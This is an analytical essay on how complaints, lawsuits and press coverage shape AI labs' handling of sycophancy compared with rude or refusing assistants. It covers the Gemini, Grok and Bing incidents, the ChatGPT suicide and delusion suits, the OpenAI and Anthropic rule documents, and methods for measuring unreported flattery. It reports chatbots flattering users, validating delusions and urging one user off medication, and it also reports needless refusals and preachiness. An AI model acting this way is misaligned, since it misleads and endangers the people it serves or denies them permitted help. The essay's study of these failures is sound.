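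In February 2024, about three weeks after Google's Gemini app began generating images of people, users started sharing historically inaccurate examples, such as Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. Gemini also refused some requests for pictures of white people. Google acknowledged the problem on 21 February and stopped Gemini from generating people the next day. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people without allowing for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended. Google did not restore images of people until the end of August, at first for paying users.

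On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic remarks on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The same day, xAI began deleting the posts and stopped Grok from replying in text. In an apology on 12 July, the company blamed an update that had been live for 16 hours. The update included instructions not to be afraid of offending people and to reflect the tone of the posts Grok was answering.

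Only the Bing chats mainly involved rudeness. Even if no user complains, companies have reasons to fix racist output and falsified history, such as advertisers, discrimination law and the opinions of their own staff. Google's and xAI's quick responses are therefore weak evidence of how laboratories treat an assistant that is merely cold or insulting. Microsoft's response is better evidence, but Bing had also made threats and tried to break up a marriage, which is far more serious than a curt reply about a business plan.

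Grok's posts were partly a case of excessive agreement. xAI said Grok had echoed extremist posts in the threads it joined, and Musk wrote that it had been "too eager to please". Unlike agreement in a private chat, the posts were public and insulted people other than the user, so many readers had a reason to object.

The damage from these three incidents was immediate and mostly brief. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $90 billion in market value on 26 February 2024, when its shares fell by more than 4% amid the Gemini controversy, but they recovered within about a month. A Turkish court ordered a block on some of Grok's posts, yet the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million six days after the outburst. Bing's hostile chats had no obvious financial cost for Microsoft.

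### Press investigations of delusions

In June 2025 the New York Times published an investigation by Kashmir Hill into people whose delusions ChatGPT had encouraged. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) summarises several of the cases. ChatGPT told one user, who suspected he was living in a false reality, to give up his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication. It also told him he could fly from a 19-storey building if he believed it hard enough. Another man, who had diagnoses of bipolar disorder and schizophrenia, formed a romantic attachment to the chatbot, became increasingly erratic and died after charging at police officers with a knife.

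OpenAI had launched GPT-4o 13 months before that article. Hill and Valentino-DeVries later reported that the Times had found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, nine of whom were hospitalized and three of whom died. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* (2026) describes users who took ChatGPT's affirmation of grandiose, paranoid or imaginary ideas as confirmation that the ideas were true.

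Such reporting can establish what ChatGPT wrote, because the reporters read the transcripts, but not that the person would have stayed well without it, especially if they had been ill before. It also shows that the press will cover misplaced agreement in depth when the consequences are dramatic enough, though the kiosk owner who loses their savings is unlikely to interest a national newspaper.

### Raine v. OpenAI

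Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 over the death by suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists their claims as wrongful death, strict product liability (under which a maker can be liable for a defect even if it wasn't careless) and negligence. Edelson PC (2026), the family's law firm, says they allege that GPT-4o made Adam psychologically dependent on it, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. According to Fortune (2025), they also allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but didn't end them, because the company put engagement ahead of his safety.

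OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In a court filing that November, it stated that the chatbot had told Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described years of suicidal thoughts and other risk factors from before he used it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes the company's appeal to a "full reading of his chat history". Both sides are relying on the same chat log. A jury would need to see much more of it than a single screenshot, since a validating reply would support the parents and a helpline number would support OpenAI.

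Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025, nearly two weeks before the April update that made GPT-4o more flattering. If his parents are right, the harm came from an earlier version that had drawn relatively few complaints. They sued four and a half months after his death.

In an earlier case, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, and Google in October 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle that case and several others, without disclosing the terms. A settlement is a cost to a company, but it doesn't establish that the company was at fault.

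### From one lawsuit to 33

Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November 2025, on behalf of six adults and a 17-year-old, four of whom had died by suicide. Fortune (2025) reported that the plaintiffs alleged OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic and manipulative. Documents or testimony supporting that allegation would be more damaging than evidence that the model flattered people, because they would show what OpenAI knew before the launch.

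The plaintiffs then asked for a single judge to handle these seven cases together with the Raines'. Five of the eight involve wrongful death claims, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). OpenAI supported the request and the Raines opposed it. Judge Stephen Murphy granted it on 3 February 2026, by which time four more cases had joined the eight. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) concerns only how the courts will manage the cases and makes no finding about ChatGPT.

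In their memorandum asking for coordination, the plaintiffs describe "heightened sycophancy to mirror and affirm user emotions" as one of five features that made users dependent. The others are a memory for intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, a habit of prolonging conversations and constant availability. A verdict against OpenAI might rest on any of the five, or on a failure to warn users, so it wouldn't necessarily show that sycophancy caused the harm.

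In July, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported about two dozen suits, a number the plaintiffs' lawyers expected to reach 50 or more. By August a new judge, Ethan Schulman, had approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (MLex, 2026). On 1 December, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Focal News, 2026) reported 33 coordinated cases.

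A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would protect the company from the stricter standards of product liability law. The families argue that ChatGPT is a product, and that OpenAI's choice to put emotional intimacy before safety made it defective. No court appears to have decided yet whether ChatGPT agreeing with a user caused any of these deaths or illnesses.

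In a related federal case, the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, claims that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide. A state suit concerns his mother's death. The Daily Journal (2026) reported that Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026 to pause the estate's suit while the state case went ahead. The ruling was also procedural, and reflected his doubt that the state case would resolve every issue.

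The newest suits differ in how much they involve agreement with the user. The advocacy organisation Tech Justice Law (2026) says the plaintiffs in two of its October cases developed psychosis over months of conversation. Mariah Hill longed to communicate with a dead loved one, and Garrett Works wanted a reliable source of information. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports a similar claim by a man with bipolar disorder about his delusions. But the father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died in April 2026, alleges that ChatGPT raised dark philosophical ideas unprompted, which would go beyond agreeing with the user.

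The Habib case also shows why such failures take so long to become known. Mathias's family had thought ChatGPT was safe. After his death, Lebanese investigators examined his devices, and his family told Focal News they heard nothing for three months. They sued in October, almost six months after he died.

### Attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission

State attorneys general, who enforce consumer protection law in the United States, began with letters. In August 2025, 44 of them wrote to leading AI companies about chatbots' harms to children. That letter followed reports that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to flirt with children, and sycophancy was not its main subject. The attorneys general of California and Delaware then wrote to OpenAI's board, according to a second Georgetown Law brief (2025). In December 2025, dozens of attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Microsoft,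 Google and other companies specifically about sycophantic and delusional output, and asked for independent audits.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Their main charge is deception. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states allege OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it was harmful. They cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent.

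The states allege much else, including dangerous medical advice, the collection of children's data and autonomous agents that commit computer crimes. OpenAI replied, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will continue to improve the model. California has also sued OpenAI, but the introduction to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns a cyberattack by the company's experimental agents in July 2026. That case should not be counted in the legal cost of sycophancy.

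The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots on 11 September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Character.AI and xAI, to explain how they test for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. The FTC can use such orders to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It doesn't appear to have published any findings from the inquiry.

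A year later, the FTC confirmed a broader investigation, which CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) reported on 30 September. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, was the first to report that by mid-October the FTC had demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents. Those demands may have little to do with agreeable chatbots, since the recent incidents at these companies include cyberattacks.

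### Early costs and late costs

The table compares the three quick scandals with the cases of reinforced delusion and suicide. Delay is the time from the release of the faulty version to wide public attention.

| Failure | Delay before wide attention | First response after that | Known cost | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing's hostile chats | About a week | A few days | Bad press | Short chats, soon loosened |
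| Gemini's images of people | About three weeks | About two days | Bad press and a brief fall in share price | No images of people for six months |
| Grok's antisemitic posts | Hours | Same day | Bad press and a partial block in Turkey | Posts deleted and instructions removed |
| Delusions and suicides linked to GPT-4o | 13 months to the Times investigation, 15 to the first lawsuit over a death | Same day as the lawsuit | 33 coordinated suits and nine state suits, with no known award | Parental controls and crisis safeguards |

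The last row combines alleged harms with several possible causes, and some of the suits concern other models. It also leaves out the April 2025 update, which caused an outcry within days.

Most of the difference is in how long people took to discover the failure, because companies responded quickly to both kinds of failure once they became public. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post about how it hoped to improve its safeguards, and it introduced parental controls 34 days later.

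This supports the view that quiet failures are costly but that the costs come late. Legal costs can also continue for years. Bernard and Hendrix point out that the states' claims resemble earlier state claims against Meta over social media, which ended in a settlement in August 2026. Many states had sued Meta in October 2023, so on a similar timetable the OpenAI cases would end in the second half of 2029.

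Delay alone wouldn't make a far-sighted company ignore these costs. If a quiet failure has a chance $q$ of leading to a cost $K$ after $T$ years, and the company discounts future money at a yearly rate $d$, its expected cost today is

$$\frac{qK}{(1+d)^T}.$$

In an invented example, a hostile reply costs a company $10 million at once, while harmful agreement has a 10% chance of costing it $200 million in two years. At a discount rate of 10%, the harmful agreement has an expected cost of $16.5 million today, so the company should worry about it more. The two-year wait reduces the expected cost by only 17%, and it matters less than whether anyone traces the harm to the assistant. If the chance that the harm is traced and the company bears the cost is 5% instead of 10%, the expected cost falls to $8.3 million, which is less than that of the hostile reply.

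Delay has a much larger effect on the people who decide on a particular release. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default 19 days before the Raines sued, so their lawsuit couldn't have influenced the model's launch, its first year of updates or GPT-5's lower rate of sycophancy. It also didn't lead OpenAI to withdraw GPT-4o quickly, since paying users could choose it for another 171 days.

The timing view works best for severe harm. A family that has lost a child has a strong reason to read the whole chat log and find a lawyer. But very few people sue, even in severe cases. The 33 suits would be one for every 17,000 users who, by OpenAI's estimate, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. This ratio is only a rough indication of how rare lawsuits are, because ChatGPT may not have harmed most of those users and many of the suits concern suicide without psychosis.

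The total cost of everyday flattery to a laboratory probably stays low. If the kiosk owner did sue, a lawyer would have to show that the assistant's praise had caused the loss. Attorneys general could change this, because they can act on behalf of many people whose individual losses are too small for a lawsuit. The harms alleged in the October complaints include poor tax advice and damage to users' critical thinking. So far, though, these are minor themes beside suicide, violence and children's safety.

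The late costs also don't directly push companies towards candour. OpenAI's parental controls protect teenagers, and in November 2025 Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended chats with its characters. California's law on companion chatbots, which took effect in January 2026, requires companies to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. None of these measures would make an assistant more likely to tell an adult that their plan leaves out wages.

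Fear of lawsuits could even produce more conspicuous failures, because refusing to discuss a distressing subject is an easy way to look careful. Laboratories would then face complaints about refusals early on, followed later by lawsuits over assistants agreeing with users. An assistant that is careful about suicide and flattering about everything else would avoid many of these complaints and lawsuits.

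### What a count of coverage would need

Nobody seems to have systematically compared the number of news stories or recorded incidents about rude or refusing assistants with the number about sycophantic ones. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit organisation, and the OECD's AI incidents monitor both collect incidents largely from news reports. They are useful for finding cases but will miss whatever journalists miss, and neither has standard categories for needless refusal and unwarranted agreement. The examples in this section are among the most famous, so they can't show how much coverage a typical failure of either kind receives.

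A simple count of articles would be misleading. Fortune's headline about the October state suits is nearly the same as AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026), but the count would treat them as two stories about AI failures. A headline search for "sycophancy" would miss both, although sycophancy is among the states' allegations. An accurate count would have to group articles by incident and search for descriptions such as "encouraged paranoia" as well as technical terms.

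The people sorting the incidents would need rules for mixed cases. Grok's posts, for example, were hateful, but xAI said they were also too agreeable. Classifying them only as offensive content would understate the coverage of excessive agreement, while classifying them as ordinary flattery would overstate it. At least two people should sort each incident independently.

Each entry would also need the dates when the assistant failed, when someone noticed, when the press first reported the failure and when the company changed something. Those dates would allow a direct test of the timing view. The count should cover several years of stories about each incident, because a first-month count would include nearly all the stories about Bing and almost none about the Raines.

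Even a good count of coverage would need to allow for how often each failure happens, how severe it is and which company is responsible. An insulting reply from Google may get more attention than a worse one from a little-known start-up. In its November 2025 brief, Georgetown Law proposed that companies categorise complaints about sycophancy, publish summary statistics and keep public logs of incidents. Researchers could compare these records with press coverage of the same products to find out whether journalists ignore quiet failures or just hear about fewer of them.

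## What labs write down as the target

Lawsuits and bad press can change an assistant only through its lab's decisions, and labs make some of those decisions public. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long descriptions of how they want their models to behave. If complaints determine what labs want, these documents should be firmer about refusals and lectures than about flattery, and new rules should appear after public outcries. OpenAI's rules mostly contradict the first prediction and only partly fit the second.

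### How written rules reach a model

OpenAI meant the first draft of its Model Spec, *Large Language Model Spec* (2024), as guidance for researchers and for the workers who label training data. If a rule requires a critique to mention a plan's main weakness, a worker comparing two replies to the kiosk owner should choose the one that mentions wages, even if the other is nicer to read. OpenAI was also working on ways for models to learn directly from the Spec.

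The Spec is mainly for people, though. According to OpenAI, it gives staff a shared vocabulary for arguing about behaviour and lets outsiders tell a fault from an intended feature. Any employee can propose a change, and those who weigh in include the legal and communications staff, who deal with lawsuits and bad headlines. OpenAI usually aims to describe behaviour no more than three months ahead of its current models, so the Spec partly describes what they already do.

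Each rule has one of five levels of authority. Nobody can override a root rule in a conversation, and only OpenAI can change a system rule. Developers can change rules at the third level. Users can switch off a user-level rule only by asking explicitly, but hints in the conversation can be enough to override a guideline. OpenAI puts honesty and the rule against sycophancy at user level and most matters of tone at guideline level. The kiosk owner's excitement may therefore justify a cheerful tone, but not a kinder verdict on the plan.

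Anthropic published its current constitution for Claude on 21 January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour the company intends Claude to have, and states that the text plays a crucial role in training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, writes that OpenAI's document mostly sets rules for action, while Anthropic's emphasises character. Rules are easier to test, but a description of character may be more useful in situations that nobody foresaw.

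### Flattery, refusals and lectures in the rules

OpenAI had written a rule against sycophancy before the April 2025 outcry. Its Model Spec of 12 February 2025 said the assistant should not agree to everything like a sycophant, and could politely push back when a request went against the user's interests. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced that version, also promised freedom to explore and debate ideas "without arbitrary restrictions". OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update ten weeks later, so the backlash against it can't have produced the rule. Earlier criticism may have helped, since OpenAI said it had based the revision partly on outside feedback.

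The Model Spec of 27 October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) says that the facts in an answer should not change with the way the user phrases the question, and that an assistant giving a critique should not be "a sponge that doles out praise". It also forbids white lies. For example, if someone who has cheated asks whether their girlfriend will ever forgive them, the assistant must not promise that she will.

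One example concerns a haiku about eating fast food in a hotel room. OpenAI shows an acceptable reply and an unacceptable one, both mostly praise. The acceptable reply also suggests adding a sensory detail and mentions that the poem doesn't follow the traditional 5-7-5 syllable pattern. OpenAI counts the other reply as a violation because it leaves this out. A user who had never heard of the pattern would see nothing wrong with that reply, so the rule prohibits a failure that hardly anyone would report.

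OpenAI also treats lecturing the user as a violation. Someone who asks whether it is bad to use fentanyl twice a week should hear about the risk of overdose and where to find support. A reply that opens by declining "in good conscience" to endorse the habit breaks the rules, although it contains much the same warning. If a user insists that the Earth is flat, the assistant should briefly note that scientists disagree and not press the point. In both cases OpenAI wants the assistant to be candid without preaching, a distinction that is easy to draw, at least on paper.

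Needless refusals also count as violations, but OpenAI doesn't treat refusing as the worst outcome. It ranks answers to factual questions, from best to worst, as follows:

1. a confident right answer;
2. a hedged right answer;
3. no answer;
4. a hedged wrong answer;
5. a confident wrong answer.

OpenAI ranks a confident wrong answer as worse than no answer, even though users notice a missing answer more easily. A company that wanted only to minimise complaints would probably rank them the opposite way, at least for errors that users seldom check.

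The rule on rudeness is easier to override than the rule on sycophancy. OpenAI explains that a user who asks for a roast should generally get one, because the request has more authority than the policy against abuse. This makes sense, since someone who asks for insults knows what to expect.

OpenAI also accepts that the assistant will sometimes annoy users for their own benefit. In another example from October 2025, a user who is fed up with being passed over for promotion asks for a resignation letter. The assistant's memory shows that the user is saving for a home and needs a stable income. OpenAI expects the assistant to raise this before drafting anything, and marks simply writing the letter as a violation. Many users would find this paternalistic, and some would surely complain.

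Anthropic also tries to rule out both kinds of failure. Its constitution warns against being condescending, moralising or preachy, and also addresses sycophancy. Amanda Askell, one of its two lead authors, told Axios in *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) that Claude can tell people things that are hard to hear, provided it isn't harsh or mean. She called this a form of care and said people like others to look out for them without being paternalistic.

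xAI's July 2025 instructions to Grok got this balance badly wrong, since they permitted rudeness and encouraged agreement at the same time.

### What changed after complaints

OpenAI has published eight versions of the Spec since May 2024. The table lists the five that followed the April 2025 rollback, beside some of the events that came before them. The descriptions of the versions come mostly from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026).

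| Version | Earlier events | Relevant changes |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2025 | Outcries over flattery in April and coldness in August | More guidance on personality, more helpful refusals |
| 27 October 2025 | Times investigation in June, Raine lawsuit in August | Rules on delusions, mania and emotional reliance |
| 18 December 2025 | Attorneys general's letter in August, seven more lawsuits in November | Principles for users aged 13 to 17 |
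| 18 August 2026 | Complaints early in the year about refusals and preachiness | Guidance on false premises and on the model's limits |
| 29 October 2026 | Eight more state lawsuits two weeks earlier | Most style rules removed, warning against unwanted lectures |

The order of events doesn't prove causation, and two weeks is probably too short for the October lawsuits to have affected a complete reorganisation. The best evidence for outside pressure is from October 2025, when OpenAI extended its rules on self-harm to delusions and mania, so that the model would acknowledge people's feelings without reinforcing false beliefs. It also added a section on supporting users' ties to the real world and discouraging emotional reliance on the assistant. OpenAI made that section a root rule, so users can't switch it off, though they can ask for ordinary flattery. The strictest rule therefore covers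 the kind of harm that had led to lawsuits. But OpenAI had been researching emotional reliance before the April outcry, so the lawsuits may have sped up a change it was already planning.

These rules should make the assistant less agreeable. Late complaints about quiet failures can therefore affect the written target too, though mostly when the failures are severe enough to reach reporters and courts.

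The September version also added a commitment to optimise replies for users' benefit, not for revenue or for keeping them on the site when that does them no good. A month later, the "Code Orange" memo set a target for growth in daily users, which gave staff a reason to favour whatever brings people back, including flattery.

Complaints about preachiness had a different effect. OpenAI published no new version of the Spec between 18 December 2025 and 18 August 2026, but its release notes from that period record at least five changes to ChatGPT's manner. OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational in January and "more measured and grounded" in February. On 3 March it introduced GPT-5.3 Instant, which used fewer caveats, and less than two weeks later it reduced teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe". In May it made the next model's replies more natural and less reliant on bullet points.

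The October 2025 Spec already counted moralising replies as violations, so OpenAI didn't need a new rule to make ChatGPT less preachy. Complaints seem to have determined when OpenAI enforced the rule. This version of the hypothesis is more plausible than one in which complaints determine what the rules say. A lab can sincerely oppose both flattery and preachiness in the same document and still work first on whichever one users are complaining about.

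The August 2026 revision is a small counterexample. In it, OpenAI clarified how the assistant should handle false or unsupported premises, such as a mistaken belief that a question takes for granted. Accepting such a premise is a typical quiet failure, and there was no obvious outcry about it before the revision.

OpenAI includes complaint costs among its concerns. One of the three goals at the start of the October 2025 Spec is to maintain the company's "license to operate" by protecting it from "legal and reputational harm". OpenAI says the goals should help resolve ambiguity about how to apply the rules, so although this goal is not a direct instruction to the model, the company's reputation could affect a close case. Both a flattering reply and a needless refusal can embarrass OpenAI, so the goal doesn't inherently favour either. But if the refusal is more likely to make the news, it would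 carry more weight in that judgement.

Another reason not to treat the Spec as a fixed standard is that when training accidentally produces behaviour that conflicts with it, OpenAI may change either the behaviour or the Spec. Some of its rules may therefore have been written to match what the models already did.

### The October 2026 rewrite

OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values in October 2026: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty, human agency and care. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 compared the new version with the August one in *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026) and found that headings such as "be warm" and "love humanity" had gone. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI was wrong to treat loving humanity as a matter of style.

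Removing an instruction to be warm may not reduce the pressure towards flattery. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that style should now adapt to what people prefer, which could mean more compliments for users who like them. OpenAI kept a stronger default for objectivity. Users can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't adopt one just because they seem to want it.

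The new text also addresses the trade-off between flattery and paternalism more directly. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI criticises both a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that privately decides what the user "really" wants. OpenAI says the model should raise consequences the user may have overlooked, then leave the decision to them.

For example, a user once asked the assistant not to let them order sweets on impulse, and now wants a lava cake. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI counts both placing the order straight away and flatly refusing as violations. The right response is to ask whether this is a deliberate exception or the user would rather wait a while. Asking one question is less intrusive than listing alternatives, as in the resignation example, and still takes the earlier request seriously.

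Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have such obvious answers that they teach little about difficult cases. The lava cake example may be one of them, because the user had explicitly asked for help with self-control. The kiosk owner, by contrast, has asked only for feedback, so the assistant must judge how much bad news to volunteer.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI also invited the public to say where it disagrees with the new balance. The replies will probably cover needless refusals better than false praise, as complaints do, and for the same reasons.

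### How far models fall short of the rules

A model can break a written rule because its training lags behind a new version of the Spec, misses unusual situations, or teaches the wrong behavior, as it did when OpenAI trained GPT-4o on thumbs-up votes in April 2025. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tried to measure the overall gap between the Spec and model behavior.

Researchers identified 225 specific requirements in the Spec and, with the help of models such as GPT-5, wrote 596 short conversations to test them. At least one researcher reviewed each conversation and an accompanying note on what would count as compliance. GPT-5 Thinking then graded each reply five times on a scale from 1 to 7. A reply counted as compliant if its median grade was 6 or 7.

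| Model | Replies that complied |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The 17-point gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking is too large to be chance, but part of it arose because OpenAI changed the Spec after training GPT-4o. The older model lost points partly for breaking rules that didn't exist when it was trained. GPT-5 Thinking also graded its own replies, which scored highest. Guo and Wolfe checked its grading against human judgements of sample replies, which should limit any bias but doesn't rule it out.

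The totals can't show which failures OpenAI put first, because every conversation counts equally. Suppose 20 of the 596 conversations test for flattery and another 20 test for needless refusals and lectures. One model fails 12 of the flattery tests and 2 of the other 20, while a second model does the reverse. If both pass everything else, both score 97.7%. The pass mark also hides how serious each failure is, since a reply graded 5 for slightly too much praise counts the same as one graded 1 for a dangerous lie.

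The weights also don't reflect how often each situation arises or how much harm it can do. For this reason, Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously. GPT-5.3 Instant, an update that OpenAI designed to reduce refusals and preachiness, scored two points higher than GPT-5 Instant. With 596 conversations, that difference could easily be chance, and even a real improvement could have come from any part of the Spec.

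Guo and Wolfe recommend comparing models within each section of the Spec instead. GPT-5 Thinking scored at least 10 points higher than GPT-4o in almost every section, and nearly 30 points higher in the section on doing the best work. They also report improvements in honesty and transparency. But a section score can mix different failures. In the October 2025 Spec, the rule against sycophancy is in the same section as rules on lying, expressing uncertainty and asking clarifying questions, so a model could raise its section score by improving on those while flattering people as much as before.

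The tests are also fairly gentle. They use short, everyday conversations, on average fewer than three per requirement. A model could pass a short test of the written rule and still give in to repeated pushback, as Naveed and Fain's more sycophantic assistants did.

OpenAI's models still flattered people in late October 2026, more than 20 months after OpenAI had written that the assistant shouldn't behave like a sycophant. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces an OpenAI notice from 29 October, the day of the new Spec, announcing an update to reduce "overly flattering language" in GPT-6. The update applied to the free and cheapest plans and to the backup model that other subscribers get when they reach their message limits, but left the main model on the more expensive plans unchanged.

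Anthropic also falls short of its written target. Its study of personal guidance used conversations from soon after it published the constitution. The automatic grader checked whether Claude would push back, hold its position when challenged, keep praise in proportion to merit and speak frankly. Claude was sycophantic in 38% of conversations about spirituality, an even higher rate than in those about relationships, according to a passage that Willison (2026) quotes. Users can rarely check advice on either subject, so few would have had grounds to complain.

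## Ways to count failures that users do not report

Anthropic measured those rates of sycophancy by having another model grade the conversations, without using complaints. If laboratories can count unreported failures this way, unequal complaint costs matter less, though how much less depends on how well the available methods work.

### Weighting complaints

The cheapest method keeps the complaints but counts each one as several failures. If a failure of kind $k$ has a chance $p_k$ of leading to a complaint, then $C_k$ complaints suggest that the number of failures was about

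$$\hat{F}_k = \frac{C_k}{p_k}.$$

Survey researchers use the same method, inverse probability weighting, when some groups of people answer less often than others.

In the earlier invented example, users reported 1.8% of refusals and 0.1% of cases of unwarranted agreement, which produced 180 complaints about refusals and 50 about agreement. Dividing each number of complaints by its reporting rate gives the true totals of 10,000 refusals and 50,000 cases of agreement. After the update, users made 144 complaints about refusals and 60 about agreement. The raw count fell from 230 to 204, but the weighted count rose from 60,000 to 68,000, so the laboratory would see that failures had become more common.

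That is the best case, because the numbers of complaints exactly matched their expected values. In practice, a month that should produce 50 complaints will usually produce between 36 and 64, so the estimate could range from 36,000 to 64,000 failures. The increase from 50 to 60 complaints could easily be due to chance. The estimate is also sensitive to small errors in $p_k$. If the laboratory thinks users report 0.05% of unwarranted agreement instead of 0.1%, its estimate doubles. The same error of 0.05 percentage points for refusals changes the estimate by less than 3%.

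The method becomes unreliable when users almost never notice a failure. Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 dangerous mistakes a month and users report one in 100,000. In about 99 months out of 100, nobody will complain and the estimate will be zero. In the other month, a single complaint will produce an estimate of 100,000. These estimates average out to the correct figure of 1,000, but each monthly estimate is far from it.

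Weighting also assumes that the chance of a failure leading to a complaint stays the same. Suppose all 50 complaints about agreement came from 10,000 blatant cases, and nobody reported the other 40,000. If training makes the blatant cases subtler but no rarer, complaints stop and the weighted estimate falls to zero, although there are still 50,000 failures. Shapira and colleagues' analysis suggests that hard training can have roughly this effect.

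### Reading a random sample of chats

To work out what share of failures users report, a laboratory has to find some failures without their help, which it could do by having people or a model read a random sample of chats. But that sample would measure the failure rate directly, so the laboratory would hardly need the complaints. If 5% of chats contain unwarranted agreement, a sample of 10,000 would contain about 500 cases, enough to place the true rate between roughly 4.6% and 5.4%. Users would probably have reported at most one of those cases, which is far too few to calculate a weight for complaints.

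Rough weights might still help in training on thumbs-down votes, by keeping complaints about refusals from outweighing the rare ones about flattery. But they would also magnify mistakes. If 10 of the 50 complaints came from users annoyed by agreement that was correct, the laboratory would count 10,000 failures that never happened.

Reading chats can reveal failures that users don't report. For a study of personal guidance, Anthropic reduced a million conversations to about 639,000, one per user, and found roughly 38,000 in which people wanted advice on their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of those where the user pushed back and 9% of those where they didn't. Users pushed back more often about relationships than about other subjects, which partly explains why sycophancy was so common there. A count of complaints wouldn't have revealed this, because a user who argues until the assistant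 gives in has got what they wanted.

Anthropic then wrote artificial relationship conversations that imitated the ways users push back, and used them to train its next models. To check the result, it took real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic and had the new model continue them as if it had written the earlier replies. This is a hard test because a model tends to stay consistent with what it has already said. In conversations about relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6, and it also improved on other subjects.

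The conversations in this check came from people who had pressed a feedback button. Both thumbs-up and thumbs-down share the conversation with Anthropic, so a user who likes a flattering reply can still supply an example of flattery. But conversations from people who never press either button are still missing. Anthropic had no comparison model trained without the new data, so it couldn't tell how much of the improvement the data caused. The grader was also a Claude model, and staff checked only a small subset of its verdicts by hand. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* found that general-purpose AI judges tend to pick the more sycophantic of two replies, so this grader could well miss some cases.

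### Testing the model directly

A laboratory can test for flattery without having to define it by asking the assistant to judge the same work twice. In one version of the prompt the user says they like a poem, and in the other they say they dislike it. The poem is the same, so any consistent difference between the ratings comes from the user's stated opinion. For the kiosk plan, the laboratory would compare the rating after "I'm really proud of this" with the rating after "I don't think much of this", and it wouldn't need to know how good the plan is.

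This test detects only flattery that depends on what the user says. A model that gives every plan five out of five has no gap, even though it flatters everyone. To detect that kind of flattery, the laboratory would also need some plans of known quality.

Pushback tests count the correct answers that a model abandons when the user objects, so they need questions with known answers. Batzner and colleagues argue that these tests aren't clearly different from ordinary robustness tests, since a model may give way because it is easily confused. They prefer a term like "agreeableness bias" unless researchers have measured how people perceive the replies. They seem right about the terminology, but the user gets a wrong answer whether the model is agreeable or confused.

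MASK, a related test, first finds out what a model believes and then checks whether it will contradict that belief under pressure from a user or a system prompt. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Sonnet 5 gives these results on 904 prompts:

| Model | Contradicted its own belief |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 4.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.1% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 8.6% |
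| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.3% |

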